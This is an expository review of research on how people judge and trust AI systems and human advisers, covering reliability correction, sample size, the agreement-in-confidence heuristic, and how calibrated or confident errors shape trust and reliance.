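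Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them instead of noise. Charles Spearman proposed a correction for it in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_c\,R_t}}$$

Here R_c and R_t are the reliabilities of the collaboration question and the trust question. If both are 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. It is 0.38 if both are 0.8, and 0.75 if both are 0.4.

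Nobody knows which of these applies, because Kural and colleagues asked each question once, and estimating reliability requires either several questions on the same subject or a second round of answers. The figure of 0.6 is an assumption, but there is some reason to expect noise. The researchers estimated that the 50 pairs take about an hour to annotate, because people must examine every model's probabilities, but the median participant finished the whole study in 35 minutes.

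The correction raises the estimate and also widens its uncertainty. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, points out that the usual confidence interval is too narrow when the reliabilities are only estimates, because it treats them as known. For a corrected correlation of 0.5, the usual interval runs from 0.20 to 0.80. If each reliability had a standard error of 0.1, Moss's formula would widen this only to between 0.18 and 0.82, so most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample. Moss's method also assumes roughly normal scores from scales with several items, so even the wider interval is too narrow for single five-point questions.

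Corrected values can be badly wrong in other ways. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1. Spearman's formula also doesn't remove a bias in the opposite direction. Some people give high marks to everything, which makes any two ratings correlate even if the attitudes behind them are unrelated.

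If the corrected correlation were 0.5, willingness and trust would still be clearly different attitudes. But the data don't rule out a correlation of 0.8, which would mean they are nearly the same attitude.

Kural and colleagues conclude from the correlation that trust may not be necessary for high collaboration ratings. To support this directly, they would need to count the people who were willing to collaborate but had little trust. The paper shows the distribution of each rating separately, so readers can't tell how many people gave both answers. But others can count them from the participants' responses, which the researchers have released.

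### Why 3.88 and 3.34 cannot be compared directly

The wording of the questions may explain the difference between the two averages, which otherwise looks like the plainest evidence that people are more willing to work with a model than to trust it. More than half of the participants chose 4 for collaboration, where it meant "probably yes", but the trust question used a scale from 1 to 5 on which 4 had no such label. Someone could answer "probably yes" to the first question and 3 to the second even if they trust the model as much as their willingness to work with it would suggest.

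Different wording could have moved either average, and so widened, closed or reversed the 0.54-point gap, without changing anyone's attitude. Fewer people would probably have said yes to the first question if it had asked whether they would let the agent do the task alone. If the second had asked about trust in "sensible" rather than "rational" decisions, more people might have given a 4, because "rational" sounds stricter.

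Comparing models on the same question avoids this problem, because the wording is the same for all of them. Davinci ranked highest for collaboration and lowest for trust, which is therefore better evidence of a divergence than the overall averages. However, its ranking is based on only six people, compared with 100 for the averages.

### Was the sample large enough?

Kural and colleagues describe their findings as initial and limited to the models, task, dataset and participants they studied. They acknowledge that unequal numbers of people rated the models and that a larger study would give more robust results. But they defend a sample of 100 as normal for their field, listing other studies with 33 to 111 participants and citing two works on sample size.

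In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) surveyed the papers from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Kural and colleagues published the final version of their 100-person study in the Extended Abstracts of the same conference in 2025. Their sample is respectable by the standards Caine found. The most common sample size was 12, and remote studies, like theirs, had a median of 77 participants and an average of 197. But Caine warns against relying on what others have done, and recommends that researchers who plan statistical comparisons calculate in advance how many people they need.

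The other is a handbook by Ronán Conroy, which the researchers cite for a margin of error of ±10% with 100 people. In the 2021 edition, *The RCSI Sample size handbook* (Conroy, 2021), that margin applies to a percentage, such as the share of people who would collaborate, and only for the whole sample. Conroy tells researchers interested in subgroups to check the smallest one. Even a margin of ±20 percentage points requires 24 people, and Davinci had six. Conroy also rejects the argument that a sample size is adequate because other studies used it.

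According to Conroy, a study needs 88 people, split into two equal groups, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations, which is roughly the difference in trust between Davinci and RoBERTa. This study had ten RoBERTa users for every Davinci user, and at that ratio about 24 Davinci users would be enough. Six in every 100 participants used Davinci, so finding 24 would take about 400 people.

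## Why people favour partners who share their confidence

People often have to judge a partner without finding out who was right. Lu and Yin (2021) point out in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that it may take years to learn whether an AI system's advice on college admissions was right. Nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done. But people can see whether the system agrees with them, and they know how sure they were of their own answer. Agreement is evidence of accuracy as long as the two don't make the same mistakes, so there can be good reasons to favour a partner who shares one's confidence.

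### How agreement can stand in for accuracy

Suppose a person and an adviser answer questions that each have two possible answers. The person is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. They agree when both are right, which has probability ab, and also when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − b), because there is only one wrong answer to give. The agreement rate is therefore

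$$A = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

A person who is 71% accurate agrees with an 80% accurate adviser on 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20 = 62.6% of questions, and with a 60% accurate adviser on 0.71 × 0.60 + 0.29 × 0.40 = 54.2%. Over enough questions, the person can therefore tell the better adviser from the worse one just by counting agreements.

| Person's accuracy | Agreement with a 60% accurate adviser | With an 80% accurate adviser | With a perfect adviser |
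|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 59% | 51.8% | 55.4% | 59% |
| 71% | 54.2% | 62.6% | 71% |
| 90% | 58% | 74% | 90% |

The method works better for people who are good at the task. Each extra point of adviser accuracy adds 2a − 1 points of agreement, which is 0.8 for someone who is 90% accurate, 0.42 for someone who is 71% accurate and 0 for someone who is guessing. The method also makes good advisers look worse than they are. Someone who is 71% accurate and treats the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy will rate an 80% accurate adviser at 62.6%. They can never conclude that an adviser is more accurate than themselves, since even a perfect adviser agrees with them only as often as they are right. Someone who knew their own accuracy could correct for this by solving the formula for b: (0.626 − 0.29)/0.42 = 0.80.

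Agreement is more informative when there are more than two possible answers, because two people who are both wrong may pick different wrong answers. With three answers, and wrong choices split evenly between the two wrong ones, the person who is 71% accurate would agree with the two advisers 59.7% and 48.4% of the time. That is a gap of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 8 when there are two answers.

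### Why a confident disagreement counts for more

Counting agreements ignores something the person knows, which is how sure they were each time. If they were 95% sure and the adviser disagreed, the adviser was probably wrong. If they were 55% sure, the disagreement says almost nothing about the adviser. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people take this into account when nobody tells them the right answer, and called the rule the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. In their model, the person's estimate of the adviser's accuracy is an average over n questions:

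$$\hat b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}c_t,\qquad c_t=\begin{cases}p_t & \text{if the adviser agrees}\\ 1-p_t & \text{if the adviser disagrees}\end{cases}$$

Here p_t is the person's confidence in their own answer to question t before hearing the advice. If the person is 95% sure, an adviser gets a credit of 0.95 for agreeing and 0.05 for disagreeing. If the person is 55% sure, the credits are 0.55 and 0.45.

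People can judge an adviser's accuracy from fewer questions if they give more weight to agreements and disagreements on answers they are confident about. Suppose a person is 95% sure of their answers to half the questions and 55% sure of the rest, and is right exactly that often. To tell an 80% accurate adviser from a 60% accurate one equally reliably, they would need a little over half as many questions with this weighting as they would if they only counted agreements.

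Pescetelli and Yeung also say that the rule lets people discover that an adviser is more accurate than they are. Their formula doesn't do this for a well-calibrated person whose mistakes are independent of the adviser's. The person in the example is right 75% of the time, but would give a perfect adviser an average credit of only about 0.71. They would do better to look only at the answers they were 95% sure of, because a perfect adviser would agree with 95% of those, which is well above the person's overall accuracy.

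### How shared mistakes mislead people

Both rules fail when the two parties tend to make the same mistakes. An adviser who thought exactly like the person would always agree with them and so appear perfect, although a perfect adviser would agree with a 71% accurate person on only 71% of questions. Even with weighing by confidence, in the example with 95% and 55% confidence, the like-minded adviser would get an average credit of 0.75, more than the perfect adviser's 0.71.

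Such overlap is common, because people read the same news, rely on the same rules of thumb and often seek out others who think as they do. High confidence can make the problem worse. Pescetelli and Yeung give the example of a guest at a blind tasting who is certain the wine is very expensive. If the guest is wrong, they may mistake a brilliant sommelier for a novice. They would presumably think well of anyone who made the same mistake.

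### Trust follows agreement when nobody reveals the answers

Pescetelli and Yeung ran three experiments to test whether people judge advisers this way. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, then said which box had more dots and how sure they were. A simulated adviser, with a woman's photograph and a recorded voice, then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer and their confidence. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, so they could work out whether the adviser had been right. The others got only a summary of their own accuracy after each block of questions.

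The researchers measured trust in two ways. Participants regularly rated each adviser from 1 to 50 on questions such as how accurate and how trustworthy she was, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. They also measured influence, a form of reliance, as how much a participant's confidence rose when the adviser agreed and fell when she disagreed.

Experiment 1 had 46 participants and four advisers, whose mistakes were independent of the participants'. Two advisers were 80% accurate and two were 60%. All four said "I'm sure" half the time and "I think" the other half. At each level of accuracy, one adviser was always right when she was sure, while the other was no more accurate when sure than when unsure. This is a difference in discrimination, though Pescetelli and Yeung call it calibration.

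Participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who were more accurate and to those whose confidence indicated whether they were right, and these advisers also influenced them more. Feedback made no significant difference, but with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. In the group without feedback, the effects on trust ratings were in the same direction but just short of significance, while the effects on influence were clear. People can evidently learn something about an adviser's quality without seeing the correct answers, as the formula predicts.

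This experiment couldn't show whether people care about agreement or accuracy, because the more accurate advisers also agreed with participants more often. Experiment 2, with another 46 people, separated the two. The program checked whether the participant's first answer was right before determining whether the adviser would agree. The table shows what would happen if a participant's first answer was right on seven of ten questions.

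| Adviser | Agrees when the person is right (out of 7) | Agrees when the person is wrong (out of 3) | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agrees | 6.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, often disagrees | 5.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, often agrees | 5.5 | 2.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, often disagrees | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |

The inaccurate adviser who often agrees is slightly more likely to agree when the participant is wrong than when they are right, so her agreement should make them less confident. A participant who is 70% likely to be right before hearing her advice is 69% likely to be right if she agrees and 75% likely if she disagrees.

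Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to the advisers who agreed with them more, and the advisers' accuracy made no detectable difference. The result was similar when the researchers used only the question about how accurate each adviser was. Agreement therefore made people believe an adviser was more accurate, not just more likeable, and believing that someone is accurate is a central part of cognitive trust.

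When participants received feedback, accuracy affected their trust more than agreement did, but agreement still raised it. They could have worked out that two advisers were equally accurate, yet they put more trust in the one who agreed with them more. The researchers suggest that confirmation bias may explain this, with people giving more weight to an adviser's support than to her opposition.

Even without feedback, the more accurate advisers influenced people somewhat more, although people didn't rate them as more trustworthy. Pescetelli and Yeung take this as a sign that participants were using their own confidence to track accuracy. But the accurate advisers disagreed mostly when the participant was wrong. People tend to be less sure when they are wrong, so a simpler possibility is that any adviser would have swayed participants more easily at those moments.

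Experiment 3 tested whether it matters when an adviser agrees. The researchers analysed 48 people and used three advisers, all of whom were 70% accurate and agreed with the participant 58% of the time. All three agreed on 30% of the questions that the participant got wrong. They differed on the questions that the participant got right:

- The "bias-sharing" adviser agreed 80% of the time when the participant was confident and 60% when the participant was unsure.
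- The "anti-bias" adviser agreed 60% of the time when the participant was confident and 80% when the participant was unsure.
- The "unbiased" adviser agreed 70% of the time in both cases.

People trusted the bias-sharing adviser most when they received no feedback, as the heuristic predicts, but with feedback they trusted her least and the anti-bias adviser most. The preference for the anti-bias adviser makes sense because support is most useful when people are right but doubt it, and adds little when they are already sure.

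The evidence that people weigh agreement by their confidence is weaker than the evidence that they respond to agreement at all. Without feedback, the bias-sharing adviser significantly outscored only the unbiased one. Her lead over the anti-bias adviser, who should have come last, could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the participants from all three experiments who received no feedback, the model that uses confidence predicted final confidence only slightly better than the model that just counts agreements.

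Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated what could happen if whole populations judged each other this way. They created two equally accurate groups of agents with opposite biases about which of two answers was more common. Without feedback, agents came to trust members of their own group more. If agents could choose whom to consult and favoured those they trusted, some bias could survive even when they learned the right answer 80% of the time. When feedback was rare, the two groups could drift to opposite extremes. The agents followed rules set by their designers, though, so it takes experiments to find out whether people choose advisers this way.

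### Choosing whom to ask

Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested this in nine online experiments with 360 people. Each participant first worked with two simulated advisers in turn, then chose which one to hear from on each question. Some participants did the dot task without feedback. Others answered questions about the dates of historical events, and some of these received feedback while getting to know the advisers. Within each task, the researchers compared a more accurate adviser with a less accurate one, a more agreeable adviser with a less agreeable one, and an accurate adviser with an agreeable one.

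The table gives the average share of choices that went to the adviser named in the first column. An asterisk marks results that differ significantly from an even split.

| Adviser chosen | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, over less accurate | 57%* | 45% | 67%* |
| More agreeable, over less agreeable | 61%* | 63%* | 52% |
| Agreeable, over accurate | 46% | 51% | 17%* |

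People chose the more agreeable adviser 61% and 63% of the time without feedback, and 52% with it. In the dot task, the two advisers were equally accurate, so the preference did participants little harm. In the dates task, the more agreeable adviser was slightly less accurate (67% against 71%). Feedback seems to have removed the preference, but the difference between 63% and 52% is not itself statistically significant, because individual choices varied so much.

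The formula explains the 45% in the top row, although that figure seems to contradict it. Participants were right on only 59% of the date questions, so the more accurate adviser agreed with them just 4 percentage points more often than the other did, and they had only 15 questions with each adviser in which to notice this gap. With so few questions, the more accurate adviser would agree with them more often only about half the time, and less often about a third of the time. In the dot task, people had 60 questions with each adviser and the gap was 8 points, so the more accurate adviser would agree more often about four times in five.

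In the dot task results in the bottom row, one adviser was 80% accurate and agreed with participants about 63% of the time, while the other agreed 80% of the time and was about 63% accurate. On average, participants had no preference between them, although some always chose the agreeable adviser and others always chose the accurate one. If people judged advisers only by counting agreements, they would have preferred the agreeable one. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that the agreeable adviser may have seemed suspicious for agreeing just as often when people were unsure. People are more likely to be wrong when they are unsure, so a good adviser should agree with them less often.

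With feedback, participants chose the accurate adviser over the agreeable one 83% of the time, the strongest preference in any of the nine experiments. People who liked agreement readily gave it up once they could see that another adviser was better.

### What this means for separating willingness from trust

These experiments count against a clean separation between wanting to work with a partner and trusting its judgement. In Pescetelli and Yeung's Experiment 2, agreement raised trust ratings both with and without feedback, which should not have happened if shared confidence affected only willingness and accuracy affected only trust. In Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, agreement also led people to choose an adviser more often, at least without feedback. The same feature of a partner can therefore increase both trust and the wish to work with it.

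The results without feedback are the reverse of what Kural and colleagues proposed for AI models. Trust ratings followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy, whereas choices between an agreeable adviser and an accurate one split evenly. This reversal is weak evidence because the trust ratings and the choices come from different people. Jaquiery and Yeung asked participants to rate their advisers' ability, likeability and benevolence, but found the answers uninformative and didn't analyse them. Choosing an adviser also differs somewhat from rating a collaborator, because participants had to hear from one of the two advisers even if they wanted to work with neither.

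The effect of feedback on both measures suggests a more modest explanation. When people can't see the answers, they use agreement to estimate accuracy, so a partner who shares their confidence seems both more trustworthy and more worth consulting. Once they learn who was right, accuracy matters more for both measures. If this explanation is correct, trust and willingness to consult a partner would diverge mainly when something other than the partner's apparent accuracy affects one of them.

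### Whether people judge AI models the same way

The advisers in these experiments had faces, and in some cases voices, so people may have treated them as human. Lu and Yin tested the same idea with an AI model. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. After each prediction, people saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. Nobody told them whether they or the model were right.

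For the first 20 questions, the researchers chose cases on which people in an earlier study had mostly agreed and felt confident, though the majority wasn't always right. One version of the model matched the majority's answer on 40% of these questions, another on 70% and a third on all of them. To keep all three at 70% accuracy, each time the researchers made a version disagree with the majority on a question the majority got right, they also made it disagree on one the majority got wrong. The last ten questions were ones people tended to be unsure about, and all three versions gave identical answers to them.

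On the last ten questions, people who had seen the model agree with them more often on the first 20 were more likely to switch to its answer when it differed from their own. They followed the model more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so agreement had increased their reliance without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

People who had seen more agreement from the model also rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable, and reported more trust in it overall, although all three versions were equally accurate. This extends Pescetelli and Yeung's finding to AI models. Because agreement raised both reliance and cognitive trust, it is harder to argue that shared confidence affects only willingness to collaborate.

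In a further experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy on the first 20 questions, either 50% or 80%, but not which answers were right. This figure then affected how much people relied on the model, and earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect. In Lu and Yin's third experiment, confident disagreements reduced reliance on a model if people had also been confident in most of their agreements with it. If they had agreed with it mainly on questions they were unsure about, confident disagreements made no difference, so people don't simply add up credits as the formula does.

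Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found a much smaller effect of agreement. They asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years of release or of starting a community sentence, and showed them an algorithm's estimate after each prediction. The first 15 cases included ten hard ones, and the algorithm agreed with each participant on nine, five or one of these. The researchers controlled the level of agreement without inventing any predictions, by switching between two real models that were about equally accurate but disagreed on the hard cases.

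Agreement had little effect on how much people later relied on the algorithm or how useful they thought it was. The few effects appeared only without feedback, and only between low and medium levels of agreement. People the algorithm had agreed with nine times didn't rely on it more than those it had agreed with five times. The researchers suggest that people may have found the algorithm redundant when it nearly always agreed with them and wrong when it nearly always disagreed.

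The heuristic can explain part of the difference between the two studies. Lu and Yin varied agreement on questions people felt sure about, and Fogliato and colleagues varied it on hard ones. For someone who is 95% sure of each answer, increasing agreement from 10% to 90% raises the adviser's average credit from 0.14 to 0.86. For someone who is 55% sure, it rises only from 0.46 to 0.54. But participants in Fogliato and colleagues' rearrest study felt much surer than that. They rated their certainty at 3.5 out of 5 on the hard cases, where they were right only 45% of the time, and at 3.9 on the easy ones. Another likely reason for the difference is that the researchers had told everyone the algorithm was well calibrated, so people had less need to judge it by whether it agreed with them.

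In this study, the algorithm's agreement had one fairly consistent effect: it changed people's confidence in themselves, and did so more than it changed their view of the algorithm. Without feedback, people who had seen a medium level of agreement rated their confidence in their own predictions 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had seen little.

### How working together can create shared confidence

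An adviser can change a person's confidence, so a person and an AI system may end up sharing confidence because they have worked together. This happened in the income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues, in which 270 people answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI, and then 40 more alone. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 questions (80%) and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was well calibrated overall. On their own, people were right only about 64% of the time.

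Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence in their own answers and the AI's 80.4%. The gap shrank while people worked with the AI and widened again after they stopped, but did not return to its original size. Some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI wasn't simply making everyone surer. It made no significant difference whether the AI gave advice, acted as an equal partner or made the decisions itself while the person watched.

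While people worked with the AI, their confidence moved towards the AI's by about 0.53 standard deviations without feedback, but only 0.32 with it. After they stopped working with the AI, people who had received no feedback were still significantly closer to its confidence than at the start, but those who had received feedback were not. Seeing the right answers probably reminded people how often they were wrong, which gave them another reason to adjust their confidence.

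The experiment had no group that answered all 120 questions without an AI, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the change. But accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so getting better at the task doesn't explain why people became more confident.

For most people, the change made calibration worse. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI. Someone who is right 64% of the time and 72% confident is overconfident by 8 points, which grows to 16 if their confidence rises to the AI's 80%. Even a perfectly calibrated AI can have this effect, because its confidence matches its own accuracy, not the user's.

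Moving towards the AI's confidence improved calibration for the 25 overconfident people whose confidence was higher than the AI's. It also helped many of the 44 who were underconfident, as long as their confidence didn't rise too far above their accuracy. The same AI can therefore improve one user's calibration and worsen another's, depending on each user's accuracy and confidence.

When the AI acted as adviser, people with a larger calibration error also made less accurate final decisions. They were more likely to keep a wrong answer after the AI had given the right one, although they were less likely to drop a right answer in favour of the AI's wrong one. Both patterns make sense if most of these people were overconfident and so gave the AI's advice too little weight.

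A person's calibration error was more strongly correlated with lower team accuracy when the person and the AI worked as equal partners and the system automatically took the more confident party's answer (−0.43) than when the AI was an adviser (−0.22). This rule relies on the more confident party being more likely to be right, and it fails when the less accurate party has adopted the other's level of confidence. However, these are correlations. The researchers didn't assign people to be well or badly calibrated, so people with poor calibration may also have differed in other ways that affected their decisions.

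When the AI acted as adviser, people gave their confidence in the final decision after seeing its answer. This final confidence differed from the AI's by only 3 points on average, compared with 8 points for their initial confidence. If people then apply the agreement-in-confidence heuristic using their final confidence, they count the AI's opinion twice. Suppose someone is 55% sure, sees the AI agree with 80% confidence, and becomes 80% sure. The AI should get a credit of 0.55 for agreeing, but it gets 0.80 if the person uses their new confidence, so part of the evidence that the AI is reliable comes from the AI itself.

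Generative AI can raise people's confidence even when a task has no single right answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In one of their two studies, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive an AI's advice or work without it. The advice made people more confident in both the AI and themselves. Because the assignment was random, the advice must have caused the increase, rather than confident people being more likely to ask for it.

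Neither kind of confidence was a good guide to the quality of the plans. The researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans than those who didn't, but they failed to check the advice thoroughly and left out important information.

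## How accuracy and calibration affect trust in an AI's judgement

People judge how reliable an AI system is from what others tell them about its accuracy, from the answers they see it get right or wrong, and from how sure it seemed each time. If they never learn the right answers, they rely on whether it agrees with them, as Pescetelli and Yeung's participants did with their advisers. A mistake they discover can reduce their trust a lot or very little, depending partly on how confident the system was.

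### Claims, errors and confidence

A claim about accuracy can raise trust even when the claim is unimpressive. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with help from a machine's predictions. They trusted the predictions more when told the machine was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency, such as five times out of ten.

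*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes earlier research in which people put more trust in systems that claimed high accuracy, but the effect was weaker once they had seen the systems do worse than claimed. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) measured how far people changed their answers towards a classifier's and away from the truth. This depended more on the classifier's accuracy than on whether its explanations reflected how it really worked.

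*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people thought a system less accurate if it failed at an easy task than if it failed at a hard one. Like a confident error, a failure at an easy task is surprising because the person had good reason to expect a right answer.

The confidence of current AI systems can mislead people into trusting their judgements too little or too much. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify an answer's author by age. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time but had an average confidence of 67%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 76% of the time but had an average confidence of 87%. Three other models did no better than guessing, but their average confidence was between 73% and 88%.

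A model's confidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of a question's four answers separately, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. The totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the answers seemed to come from the user, and from 198% to 315% when they seemed to come from the model.

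### Why a confident error should cost more trust

Suppose two systems each answer a question that has two possible answers. One claims to be 95% sure and the other 60%, and both are wrong. Before this, the user was 80% sure that each system was right as often as it claimed, and thought that otherwise it was just guessing. If c is the confidence a system claims, Bayes' rule gives the user's belief in that claim after one error:

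$$P(\text{claim true}\mid\text{error})=\frac{0.8\,(1-c)}{0.8\,(1-c)+0.2\times 0.5}$$

| | Claims 95% | Claims 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error if the claim is true | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of an error if the system is guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Belief in the claim before the error | 80% | 80% |
| Belief in the claim after the error | 29% | 76% |
| Expected accuracy before the error | 86.0% | 58.0% |
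| Expected accuracy after the error | 62.9% | 57.6% |
| Correct answers needed to restore the belief | 4 | 2 |

If a system is said to be right 95% of the time, an error is strong evidence against that claim, because a guesser who is wrong half the time makes errors ten times as often as a system that accurate. An error is little evidence against a claim of 60% accuracy, because a system that is right 60% of the time makes errors nearly as often as the guesser. After one more error from each, the user should still expect the first system to be slightly more accurate on the next question, because it started with more trust, although it has lost far more.

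The error matters this much because it came first. If it had followed 19 correct answers, the user should have remained almost certain of the claim. This assumes the system doesn't change. A user who suspects an update has made it worse has good reason to give recent errors more weight.

### How confident errors damage trust, and how slowly it returns

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to study what happens to users' trust after an AI makes a series of confident errors. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence. For each one, they said whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their verdict, and then found out whether they had won. Because the questions were about made-up facts, participants could judge the answers only by the AI's confidence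 and its record.

The main experiment had three groups of about 30 people. For the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time throughout. It showed 45% to 85% confidence when right and 20% to 55% when wrong. The other groups had the same AI except on questions 11 to 15. On those questions, one group saw only wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, and the other saw only right answers with 10% to 40% confidence.

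The researchers call the control group's AI calibrated, but its average confidence was only about 57%, 13 points below its accuracy. Its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of about 0.96. Someone who accepted every answer with at least 45% confidence and rejected the rest would have judged the answers correctly 91% of the time. The control group did so 89% of the time, so people learned to read the AI's confidence about as well as they could have.

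People who saw the five confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and only 78% of their verdicts were right. Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Right verdicts up to question 40 | Right verdicts after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
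| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error didn't significantly reduce people's bets. Five errors clearly reduced them, and seven or nine didn't reduce them further, although people's verdicts got worse.

After question 40, people who had seen five confident errors were right in 90% of their verdicts, almost as often as those who had seen none, but they still bet 1.5 cents less. This caution cost them money, because at 90% accuracy each cent bet earns 0.8 cents on average, so they should have bet the full 10 cents every time. They had evidently learned to judge the AI accurately again but were still less confident when betting. They may have feared another run of errors, which is reasonable after seeing one.

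Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the AI made confident errors only on trivia or only on maths, people's bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other.

No group saw a run of errors made with low confidence, so the game doesn't directly test whether confident errors damage trust more. But the control group would have seen about 18 errors in 60 questions, nearly all made with low or middling confidence, and its bets still rose from their starting level, so these errors evidently did little damage.

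The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust in the AI. Someone who is sure can bet 10 cents that an answer is wrong, so a low bet shows that people doubt their own verdict. The researchers preferred bets to asking people how confident they were because what people report can differ from what they do. Because the game measures behaviour, it can't show how people would have rated their trust.

An apology may restore some trust after an error, but perhaps not much in the system's competence. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot failed at construction-style tasks, as planned, and then apologised. People's trust partly recovered, but the improvement had more to do with how the robot communicated than with how competent it seemed. People aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust they had regained.

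### Learning to correct for misleading confidence

If people can learn how an AI's confidence misleads them, they can correct for it instead of distrusting all the AI's judgements. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether 200 people could learn this. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the answer was right before finding out. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

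The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence followed one of four patterns. The table shows how often people judged it correctly.

| AI's confidence | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: high when right, low when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident: the same pattern, shifted up | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident: the same pattern, shifted down | 62% | 88% |
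| Reversed: low when right, high when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for over- and underconfidence as easily as they learned the standard pattern. The reversed pattern was much harder. By the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people who faced it had not learned it, compared with fewer than 15% for each of the other patterns.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person converts the AI's confidence c into their own estimate v of the probability that it is right:

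$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Both change after each answer, and change more when the outcome is more surprising.

In the overconfident condition, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. With these averages, people initially thought the AI was right 65% of the time when it claimed 50%, and about 86% of the time when it claimed 90%. By the end, those estimates were 13% and nearly 99%. People had stopped believing the AI's less confident answers, but they believed its most confident ones more than before.

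The model's results also fit the Bayesian argument about confident errors. With the same starting values, a wrong answer at 90% confidence lowers baseline trust (b) by about 0.40, and one at 50% lowers it by 0.30. A right answer at 90% raises it by only 0.04, so one confident error cancels the gain from about ten confident successes. The researchers designed the model to react more to surprises, so this result isn't independent evidence for the argument, but the model did predict people's judgements correctly 75% of the time.

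People would probably learn more slowly outside the laboratory. In the experiment, the AI's confidence separated right and wrong answers so well that someone who knew the pattern could have told whether an answer was right 97% of the time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that real language models separate them less well, usually with an AUC of only 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. Their users also rarely find out straight away whether each answer was right.

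### Do people notice miscalibration without feedback?

An experiment on recognising cities suggests that people don't notice when an AI is somewhat overconfident or underconfident. The 126 participants said whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

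After ten photographs without feedback, the three groups rated their trust in the AI's predictions at 4.99, 5.17 and 5.22 out of 7. These differences were not significant, so miscalibration had no detectable effect on trust ratings. But it did affect how people relied on the AI. On the next 30 photographs, they accepted more wrong answers from the overconfident AI and rejected more right answers from the underconfident one.

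Feedback on ten photographs would not have been enough to reveal the problem either. A person would need to see about 140 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that an AI whose stated confidence is 80% is right only 70% of the time.

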